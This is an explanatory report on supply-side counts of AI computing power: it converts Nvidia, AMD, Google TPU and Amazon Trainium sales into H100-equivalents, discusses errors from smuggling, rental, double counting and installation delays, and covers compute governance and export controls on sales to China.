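# Blind spots in supply-side counts of AI computing power

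## What a supply-side count measures and why governments and researchers want one

A supply-side count estimates how much AI computing power exists in the world, and who has it, from what chip companies disclose about their production, sales or revenue. An analyst works out how many chips of each model those figures imply and adds the chips together. People in the field call the sum "compute", meaning how many calculations the whole stock of chips could do per second if every chip ran at the speed on its specification sheet.

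Chip companies do not publish full counts of the AI chips they sell. Nvidia, the largest of them, has given occasional totals for some product lines, and most of the others disclose less. The main public count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The database combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and the top of most of its 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI estimates that the makers it follows had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly half of them that year.

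### Chips, dies, memory and the rules on selling them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training AI models and running them once trained (inference). Common examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The H100 is a Hopper GPU.

A die is the single piece of silicon that does the computing. One packaged chip may hold more than one die. An H100 has one, and a Blackwell chip has two. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Most leading AI chips need HBM.

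Cloud rental is the sale of time on chips that the customer uses over a network but never possesses. An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods to certain countries or requires a licence for it. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips bound for China since 2022 and has changed the limits several times. Nvidia designed slower chips to comply, but the government banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, then licensed sales of the stronger H200 late that year.

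### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e.

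Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, offers a case at the other end of the scale. Epoch AI rates its main product, the Siyuan 590, at 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

512 / 1,979 = 0.26 H100e

Cambricon sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2025, or some 28,500 H100e. That conversion relies on a doubtful performance figure, 512, from one press article. Other reports give the chip 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and an analyst report gives it a "total processing performance" (operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number) of 4,493. On those measures, the Siyuan 590 has 0.35 or 0.28 times the H100's performance. The 16-bit figure would put the same 110,000 chips at about 38,500 H100e, a third more.

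For most chips the choice of number format matters little, because peak speed roughly doubles each time the numbers halve in length. *Chip Specifications*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8. But where a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rating, so a chip that equals an H100 on 16-bit work counts as half an H100. Blackwell chips can also work at 4 bits, which greatly changes national comparisons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026 if no American chips reached China. With Blackwell's 8-bit rating, the United States would gain 21 times as much as China, and with its 4-bit rating, 49 times as much.

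The H100e does not count memory. The H100 and H200 contain the same die, so both score 1.0 H100e, but the H200 has six HBM stacks of a newer type where the H100 has five, and IFP notes that this makes it the better chip for inference. The unit also leaves out the links between chips, although large models run across many chips that must constantly exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to raw speed shows capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) growing 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Software is not counted either, though a chip approaches its rated speed only when the programs that feed it keep its circuits busy. Epoch AI calls the H100e "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". It works well enough for estimating the size and growth of the world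 total, but it is less reliable for comparing a fleet of Nvidia chips with a fleet of Chinese ones, which is the comparison governments most often want.

### The case for watching compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for compute governance, meaning rules that steer AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips it runs on. Their starting point is that the other ingredients of AI are hard to hold on to. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost after publication, and nobody has a good measure of talent. Chips are physical objects, and the argument gives compute four useful properties:

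- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can cut other people off from it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment.
- It is quantifiable, since chips can be counted and have measurable speed, memory and bandwidth.
- Few firms make it. In early 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

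A supply-side count depends on chips being quantifiable and on a small number of companies making them. An analyst can estimate the world's stock from the accounts of a few companies only while those companies supply most of it, and this has become less true since 2024 as Google and Amazon have increased production of their own designs. The count doesn't require detectability, because the analyst never has to find a data centre. It doesn't require excludability either, but a government would have little reason to act on a count of who has the chips if nobody could withhold them.

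Sastry and colleagues expect compute to help governments see who is developing AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules on those who do. A count helps mainly with the first of these. They consider estimates from public information too coarse to be sufficient alone, and discuss stronger measures, such as an international registry where makers and resellers would report each chip transfer. A US executive order took a partial step in October 2023 by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

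Proponents of counting compute also acknowledge problems that even an accurate count would not solve. Compute is a fair proxy for risk in general-purpose frontier models but a poor one for some narrow models that need few chips. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and a registry would hold commercial secrets that thieves might target. How much counting errors weaken the proponents' case depends on the size of the errors.

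Arms control is one use for a supply-side count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require owners of clusters above a set size to declare them. Authorities would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, start-ups and server builders, and international inspectors would spot-check samples. An undeclared cluster would appear as a difference between chips sold and chips declared, so an error in the sales total would either suggest undeclared chips that don't exist or conceal real ones.

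Researchers need the total to calculate what share of the world's computing power a dataset covers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used production and sales estimates to calculate that its dataset of large AI systems covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the state of the computing stock among some 400 open research questions, alongside whether compute governance is viable at all.

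A wrong count can also do damage. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

### Omitted chips, misplaced chips and unseen users

Counts built from sales go wrong in three main ways. They miss some chips, so the world total is too low. They place other chips under the wrong country or owner, as when smugglers carry a chip from its declared buyer to a forbidden one. They also credit compute to the owner of the chips, usually a cloud company, when other people or firms are using it.

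Suppose the world has 100 identical chips and two countries, A and B, and that A restricts chip sales to B. Chip makers' accounts show 90 sales, 80 to buyers in A and 10 to buyers in B. The other ten chips don't appear in any sales figures because a technology company in A designed them for its own data centres. Smugglers have moved five of A's chips to B, and a cloud company in A rents 20 of its chips to a laboratory in B.

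| | World total | Held in A | Held in B | Used by A | Used by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales accounts alone | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Add the 10 omitted chips | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Move the 5 smuggled chips | 100 | 85 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| Reassign the 20 rented chips | 100 | 85 | 15 | 65 | 35 |

Only the omitted chips change the total. Smuggling and rental leave it at 100 but change who appears to hold or use the compute. Together they take B from 10% of the world's compute to 35% of its use. Most of that rise comes from rental, which involves no shipment to B. Omitted chips also change the shares, in a direction that depends on where those chips are. Here, counting them lowers B's share slightly, from 11% to 10%. If the ten missing chips had been B's own production, B's holdings would have doubled.

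Published figures are easy to misread. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and its cloud partners owned virtually all of it, so a list of owners credits that compute to companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's list also leaves out smuggled chips unless the reader switches on a separate category for them.

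Sales figures cannot reveal users, so a regulator has to ask the cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which providers would report twice a year to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, or to accredited auditors, how much work each customer had run:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

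A customer who ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days at half their 16-bit peak would have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A supply-side count estimates the number of chips and their peak speed, but only for the world or for an owner. Utilisation and running time appear in the provider's logs and bills.

### Chips counted twice and chips not yet running

Errors can also make a count too high. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The small print on his slide showed that he was counting each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so Epoch AI interprets the figure as 3 million chips. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, an analyst who took 6 million as the number of chips would have overcounted by about 7.6 million H100e, more than a third of the estimated world total.

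Double counting can also occur when chips are resold. Nvidia sells many chips through server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, so adding their AI sales to Nvidia's would count the same hardware twice. Counting compute by user poses the same problem, since Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, the compute could be attributed to either company, and Epoch AI estimates that such choices shift its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

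Other chips exist but are not yet running. Nvidia and its competitors book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. The makers in its database sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025. If sales had been steady, a lag of one quarter would leave at least 2.5 million of the 20 million H100e waiting to start at the end of the year. Sales were rising, so the true number would be higher. Epoch AI also does not subtract worn-out chips, which makes the count of working chips too high, but the effect is small while recent purchases make up most of the stock.

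### The order of the corrections

A supply-side count starts with the total, because shares of a wrong total are also wrong. Analysts get a baseline by dividing Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue by estimated chip prices. They add the chips that large technology companies design for themselves, then smaller makers' chips and older and consumer hardware, then China's own production. Next, they correct for chips smuggled to China and for rented or resold capacity, which affect the shares but not the total. Each estimate has its own range of error, and these ranges have to be combined before anyone can say which policies the remaining gaps weaken.

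Epoch AI publishes separate datasets on the sales, owners and users of AI computing power. The sales series estimates the total. The owners series, launched in April 2026, divides that total among large cloud companies, one AI developer, Chinese buyers and a remainder labeled "Other", but doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched the users series in September, covering five leading AI developers. Because the owners series takes its totals from the sales series, any error in the sales series carries over. The user estimates are somewhat more independent. For example, OpenAI's figure starts from the electrical power the company says it uses, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e against 1.74 million.

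## Counting the chips that Nvidia and AMD sell

Most of the world total comes from dividing Nvidia's and AMD's revenue by the prices of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e in the count at the end of 2025.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's accounts list "Data Center" sales separately from sales of gaming and car chips, and divide the Data Center sales into Compute and Networking. Networking covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute covers the chips, the servers that Nvidia builds around some of them, and a little software and cloud rental. Epoch AI starts from the Compute figure and assumes that 95–99% of it came from hardware.

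The next step is to divide that revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial ones on earnings calls. They said, for example, that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. The split matters because the amount of computing a dollar buys varies widely by chip. At Epoch AI's average prices, $1 billion buys 83,000 H20s, the weakened chip Nvidia made for China, which provide about 12,500 H100e. The same sum buys 23,000 B300s, the later of the two main Blackwell models, which provide nearly 59,000 H100e.

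Finally, the analyst divides each model's revenue by its average price. In the quarter from August to October 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $43.03 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Hopper sales were about $2 billion and H20 sales about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Blackwell accounted for the rest, with about two-thirds of its revenue coming from the B300.

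- Hardware revenue: $43.03 billion × 0.97 = $41.7 billion
- Blackwell revenue: $41.7 billion − $2.05 billion = $39.7 billion
- B300: $26.5 billion / $43,000 = 615,000 chips
- B200: $13.2 billion / $37,000 = 358,000 chips

That makes about 973,000 Blackwell chips, or 2.5 million H100e, in one quarter. The quarterly table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 277,000 Blackwell chips for the 26 days of October that fell inside the quarter, the same daily rate. Both calculations use the same prices, so the agreement shows only that the hand calculation follows the same method.

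Adding up the rows of that table from the start of 2022 to late October 2025 gives the Nvidia baseline:

| Chip | Price range used | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.90 million | 0.32 | 0.28 million |
| H100 and H200 | $22,000–35,000 | 4.31 million | 1.0 | 4.31 million |
| A800, H800 and H20 (for China) | $10,000–35,000 | 1.73 million | 0.15–1.0 | 0.38 million |
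| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.60 million | 2.53 | 4.05 million |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 0.94 million | 2.53 | 2.37 million |

The total is 11.4 million H100e. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its quarters do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI therefore spreads each quarter's sales evenly over its days. When sales are rising, this puts slightly too many chips in the earlier calendar quarter but does not change the cumulative total.

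### Prices and the Monte Carlo estimate

Price is the weakest input, because large customers negotiate in private. Epoch AI found three kinds of evidence for the B200's price. Huang said in 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000–40,000. A breakdown of its parts suggests a production cost of about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000–32,000 at Nvidia's usual profit margins. Analysts' prices for a complete rack of 72 chips work out to $36,000–49,000 per chip, but that includes networking, which Nvidia records separately. Epoch AI settled on $33,000–42,000 and called the choice "somewhat unprincipled".

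A Monte Carlo estimate carries such ranges through to the final count. A computer repeatedly draws a price for each chip and values for the other uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, calculating the number of chips each time. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results form the confidence interval. For the B300 in July–September 2025, the estimate is 541,000 chips, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. The top of the interval is about 1.4 times the bottom, a smaller ratio than for most chips in the database. The price range alone would produce a ratio of 1.3.

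The interval reflects only the uncertainty the analyst put in. If every price in a generation is 15% too high, or the analyst has misread an earnings comment, repeating the draw ten thousand times will not reveal the error. Checking the estimate against an outside figure can, and Nvidia has supplied two such figures.

### The Hopper generation by hand

From February 2022 to October 2025 Nvidia's compute revenue came to $263.5 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of it, a little under half, to H100s and H200s sold outside China. At an average price of about $30,000:

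$126 billion / $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

The full model, with prices that vary by year, gives 4.3 million.

In late 2025 Huang announced that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, which is $25,000 each. The two chip counts are close, but the revenue figures are not. Applying Huang's price to Epoch AI's revenue would give 5 million chips, a quarter more than he announced. Both of his numbers look rounded, which may account for some of the $26 billion difference. Some of the revenue may also have paid for things other than H100s and H200s:

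- Server parts. One estimate puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38% above that of its chips. But Nvidia sold only a minority of its chips in servers of its own, so these parts probably made up less than 10% of its data-centre revenue.
- The L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that Epoch AI leaves out for lack of data. An analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, far too little to fill the gap.
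- Software and cloud rental, if they brought in more than the assumed 1–5%.
- A100 or Blackwell chips, if Epoch AI misjudged the split between generations.

The match on Hopper chips is also weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a code error that had set 2024 and 2025 prices too high. The correction pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the researchers raised their price assumptions, and the total barely changed. That was a reasonable use of the best evidence available, but Nvidia's disclosure can't independently confirm a model that was adjusted to fit it.

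### The Blackwell gap

Nvidia's other figure, 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, is the better test, and the model does worse on it. The model estimates 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. Even if every quarter's sales had been at the top of the model's 90% interval, the total would be 2.97 million.

The 3 million figure comes from halving the 6 million dies on Huang's slide. Rounding on the slide might explain part of the gap, but 2.54 million chips would contain about 5.1 million dies, and Epoch AI thinks the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up. Nvidia also counts dies for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so analysts will have to halve future figures too.

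A second statement from Nvidia suggests that the model's estimate is too low. The company reported that by April 2025 large cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of its 72-chip racks a week. At that rate they would have installed up to 936,000 chips in a quarter, compared with the model's 651,000 for April–June. The comparison is loose because that rate may not have held for the whole quarter.

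Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true. Epoch AI may have credited too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to about 4 million chips and add some 230,000 Blackwells, which closes half the gap. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high. Its model puts Blackwell revenue at about $100 billion, so 3 million chips would average $33,000 each instead of $39,000. That is possible if Nvidia sold more standalone chips and fewer complete racks than Epoch AI assumes. Some of the chips may also have been B100s, a cheaper and slower version that Epoch AI groups with the B200, in which case the extra chips would add less compute than the same number of B200s.

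The errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.8 million in the model and 7 million in Nvidia's figures. They don't cancel as closely in computing power, because one Blackwell counts as two and a half Hoppers. The two generations total 10.7 million H100e in the model and 11.6 million in Nvidia's figures. If Nvidia's figures are right, the model is about 7% too low for these two generations, which make up most of Nvidia's output.

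### AMD

AMD's Instinct AI chips are harder to count because AMD reports them in the same "data center" revenue line as its EPYC server CPUs. An analyst must estimate the AI share of that revenue before dividing by price. For 2024, Epoch AI relies on AMD's statements that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion for the year and that MI300 chips brought in over $1 billion in the second quarter. It interpolates the other quarters, with Instinct's share of data center revenue rising from about 30% to 47%.

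Estimates of Instinct's share of revenue are even less precise for 2025. AMD's data-centre revenue was $3.24 billion in the second quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips made up 25–40% of it, or $0.8–1.3 billion. Most of these chips were MI300Xs, which cost $10,000–15,000 each. If all of them were MI300Xs, AMD sold between 53,000 and 130,000, a far wider range than for Nvidia. Epoch AI's model, which also allows for newer, more expensive chips, has a median of about 77,000.

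AMD's prices also vary by customer. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 for an MI300X, and Epoch AI estimates that the later MI325X, which sold poorly, cost between $10,000 and $20,000. AMD designed another model, the MI300A, mainly for scientific computing rather than AI. Epoch AI estimated its price from the cost of El Capitan, a supercomputer that uses 44,500 of them.

This uncertainty has little effect on the world total. According to Epoch AI's quarterly table, AMD sold about 800,000 AI chips, or 1.0 million H100e, from the start of 2024 to September 2025. A 50% error in that figure would change the world total by about 2.5%. The Blackwell gap, at about 1.2 million H100e, is larger than everything AMD sold in the period, so an analyst with limited time would do better to study Blackwell prices.

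### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were already running. If installation takes a quarter, the chips running then were roughly those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e out of 20 million. If it takes two quarters, the figure is 12 million.

There is little evidence on the true delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from its hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". These figures leave out any time that chips spend with server builders, so the full delay can be longer. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Technical problems can also lengthen the delay, as in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many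 Blackwell installations for months after cloud companies had the servers.

Using one typical delay for all chips can also mislead. Suppose two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running at once. An analyst who applied the typical delay of one year would count only the chips sold by the end of 2024 as running at the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so this count would include only a third of it, about 6.7 million H100e. The true figure would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold in 2025 would already be running.

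A developer's share of computing power, like the total, depends on whether the count covers chips sold or chips running. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is under 9% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. It is 11% of the compute running by then if chips take one quarter to start operating after sale, and over 14% if they take two quarters. Epoch AI's user estimates cover operating chips, so dividing them by the sales total understates every developer's share.

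### Sales in 2026

The chip-ownership data behind Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* ends in December 2025, but Nvidia's results run to October 2026, so the same method can give a rough count for the later months.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was $81.6 billion, including $75.24 billion from data centres, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. Epoch Times' *輝達營收翻倍 H200晶片斷供中國* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year before. The estimates below assume that data centres made up 92% of revenue in the October quarter, as in the April quarter, that Compute made up 84% of data-centre revenue, as in late 2025, and that every chip was a B300 at $43,000.

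| Quarter | Total revenue | Compute hardware | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $42 billion | 1.05 million | 2.5 million |
| February–April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $61 billion | 1.4 million | 3.6 million |
| August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $87 billion | 2.0 million | 5.1 million |

If Nvidia's sales in the missing quarter, May–July 2026, were midway between those of the quarters before and after it, the company sold about 13 million H100e in nine months. That is about as much as it had sold in the previous four years.

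Several of these assumptions are shaky. Networking revenue has been growing much faster than Compute revenue, and Mujtaba reported price rises on existing chips, so the estimated number of chips may be too high. On the other hand, Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* reported that Rubin was in full production by the summer, and newer chips generally give more computing per dollar. Huang's figure of $500 billion for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026 (S&P Global, 2025) can't replace sales data, because he was describing demand, including demand for chips that Nvidia had yet to make.

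Nvidia's share of about 60% implies that all makers together sold some 21 million H100e in the nine months, bringing the cumulative total to a little over 40 million by October 2026. This is consistent with a separate estimate from Epoch AI, which in May expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026. That growth would put the total at 36–50 million by the end of October. Since installation takes three months, perhaps 35 million of the 40 million would be running.

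### Licensed sales to China

Chips that Nvidia sells legally to China are part of its reported revenue, so the method includes them in the world total and can place them in the right country. (Smuggled Nvidia chips are in the revenue too, but under another buyer.) The rows for China-only models in Epoch AI's table add up as follows, with a separate estimate for the H200:

| Chip | Main period of sale | Chips | H100e |
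|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 – October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Early 2023 – October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 – April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| H200 | August – October 2026 | 80,000–110,000 | 80,000–110,000 |

The table's figure of 963,000 H20s in 2024 is close to the analysts' estimates of about 1 million that Reuters reported. China supplied about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, but H20s made up only about 4% of the H100e that Nvidia sold that year, so revenue can be a misleading guide to compute.

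H20 sales nearly stopped after the ban of April 2025. The US government began reviewing licences in late July, according to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), but large orders never followed. The $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 would be around 4,000 chips. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described China sales in that quarter as essentially zero.

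AMD designed the MI308X for the Chinese market, but Epoch AI is unsure whether AMD shipped it in quantity before the US blocked exports in April 2025. AMD took an $800 million charge because of the block.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department published a rule that allowed licensed sales of stronger chips to China. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fell within its limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth, and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* judged that the government would probably approve only those two. For each model, exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimated this cap at about 1 million H200s and noted that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated it at almost 900,000.

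Deliveries were far below the cap. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026 but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In November the company disclosed $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October and said it had stopped shipping (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At the $22,000–30,000 that Hopper chips sold for elsewhere in 2025, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 110,000 H200s, about a tenth of what the rule allowed. The number would be lower if Nvidia's price also covered the 25% tariff that the US government collected by routing the chips through the United States (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

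The difference between licences and deliveries is large enough to change a forecast of China's computing power. McGuire calculated that 1 million H200s would raise the compute installed in China in 2026 by 250% compared with Chinese chips alone. By the same arithmetic, the chips Nvidia delivered in the quarter to October would raise it by 20–27%. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), Nvidia has left further sales of these chips out of its forecasts.

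## Adding the chips that large technology companies design for themselves

When Google installs a chip of its own design in its own data centre, its accounts record no sale. The cost goes into capital expenditure, together with buildings, power equipment and the Nvidia chips Google also buys. The same is true of the chips that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Analysts can sometimes estimate the number of these chips from a supplier's revenue. Otherwise they rely on satellite pictures of data centres and what the company chooses to announce.

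### Google's TPUs, by way of Broadcom

Google develops the architecture of its TPUs (tensor processing units). The chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders production from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter. This revenue includes networking products, but its managers have said on earnings calls that custom AI chips make up roughly 65–70%. Subtracting what other customers paid from the custom chip revenue leaves the amount Google paid.

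For Broadcom's 2024 financial year, Google's share of custom chip revenue is fairly easy to estimate by subtraction. AI revenue was $12.2 billion, so custom chips brought in $8–8.5 billion. The only other large customer was Meta, which disclosed about $987 million of spending with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

For the 2025 financial year, which ended on 2 November, Google's share is a guess. Epoch AI puts it at around 90%:

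$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.9 = $11.7 billion, or about $12 billion

Two rough checks support this. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75% in 2025, and raising the 2024 bill by the same proportion gives $12–13 billion. Financial analysts' models give $11–13 billion.

The next step is a price, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI builds one from the cost of parts:

- The logic die, from reported wafer prices, the size of the die and the share of dies that work.
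- High-bandwidth memory, from its price and the amount on each chip.
- Packaging, from TSMC's revenue and capacity for joining dies and memory.
- Power components, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, estimated at 50–65%. Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin Google would pay $5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500, and at 50% it would pay $10,000.

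The table below divides the year's $12 billion among TPU versions, in proportions derived from the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Versions ending in "e" are smaller and cheaper, while v5p and v7 are larger chips suited to training.

| TPU version | Price range | Median price | Google's spending | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
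| v5e | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $0.8 billion | 0.30 million | 0.20 | 0.06 million |
| v5p | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $1.3 billion | 0.22 million | 0.46 | 0.10 million |
| v6e | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $8.9 billion | 2.17 million | 0.93 | 2.02 million |
| v7 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $1.0 billion | 0.08 million | 2.33 | 0.19 million |

The total is about 2.8 million chips, or 2.4 million H100e. Most of it depends on v6e. At the high end of that version's price range, $8.9 billion buys 1.8 million chips, and at the low end it buys 2.6 million.

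The split between TPU versions matters even more than the prices, because a dollar spent on v6e buys about three times as much compute as a dollar spent on v5e. The evidence for the split is also thinner. Google and the press say little about it, so Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with people who know the industry. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised the split after experts said that Google's suppliers switch quickly from one generation to the next instead of making both for several quarters. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and estimated spending by 3%, but it raised estimated TPU compute by 36%, or about 0.8 million H100e, to a cumulative total of about 3.1 million.

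### An $8,000 or a $12,000 chip

One semiconductor research firm puts the v7 at $8,000. Its prices for v5e, v5p and v6e nearly match Epoch AI's, so its v7 figure deserves some weight. Another analyst estimated $13,000, and the news site The Information reported $12,000.

The choice between the two chip prices made little difference in 2025, because production of v7 had barely begun. A billion dollars buys 83,000 chips at $12,000 each or 125,000 at $8,000. The extra chips would add about 0.1 million H100e, or 4% of the year's TPU compute.

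By 2026 the choice of price had a large effect on the count. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to the investor site TIKR. If custom chips were still 65–70% of this, TPUs were 78% of custom chips (a share the bank HSBC forecast for 2026), and every TPU was a v7, TPU revenue would be about $8.8 billion. That would correspond to 730,000 chips at $12,000 each or 1.1 million at $8,000, a difference of about 0.85 million H100e in a single quarter. The model's stated uncertainty doesn't cover this difference, because the price range in the table stops at $9,800.

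The higher price looks more likely. If a v7 costs about $5,000 to make, the lower price of $8,000 leaves Broadcom a margin of 37%, but on an earnings call in early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that margins on custom AI chips had fallen even to 45–50%. The lower price could still be right if Epoch AI has overestimated the cost of the parts.

In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 65% more chips than in the second quarter, and twice the compute because the newer chips are faster. The hand calculation at $12,000 gives a similar number, but Epoch AI favours that price, so the agreement is weak evidence.

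### Amazon's Trainium and the missing million

Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips, and the outside firms that help, Marvell and Alchip, earn much less from the work than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2, the main model of 2024 and 2025, costs Amazon about $4,000. Amazon has the largest capital budget of the big cloud companies, and a sizeable part of it pays for warehouses. Miscounting Trainium2s by a million, or about $4 billion, would not show up in that budget.

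Epoch AI therefore started from buildings. Amazon has built two very large sites for the AI developer Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, as part of a programme called Project Rainier. From satellite pictures and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that the two sites held about 1.03 million Trainium2 at the end of 2025. Getting from there to a total takes two more numbers:

total = chips at the two sites / Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 / Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

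Epoch AI puts the first share at 70–85%, using a SemiAnalysis estimate of how much Trainium capacity Anthropic had before the sites opened. It calls the second, 60–90%, a rough guess. Dividing 1.03 million by the middle values, 0.78 and 0.75, gives about 1.8 million chips. A Monte Carlo estimate using the ranges gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was higher still, at 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Its table gave no interval, only a note that the researchers were "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match Amazon's figure.

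Most of the mistake probably lay in the shares of Trainium2 chips assigned to the two sites. If the count at those sites was right, they held 74% of all Trainium2 chips, whereas a total of 2.5 million implied 41%. The researchers had assumed a large fleet elsewhere that did not exist. The site count may also have been too high, because Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 chips in Indiana by October, and Epoch AI's figure for December was 714,000.

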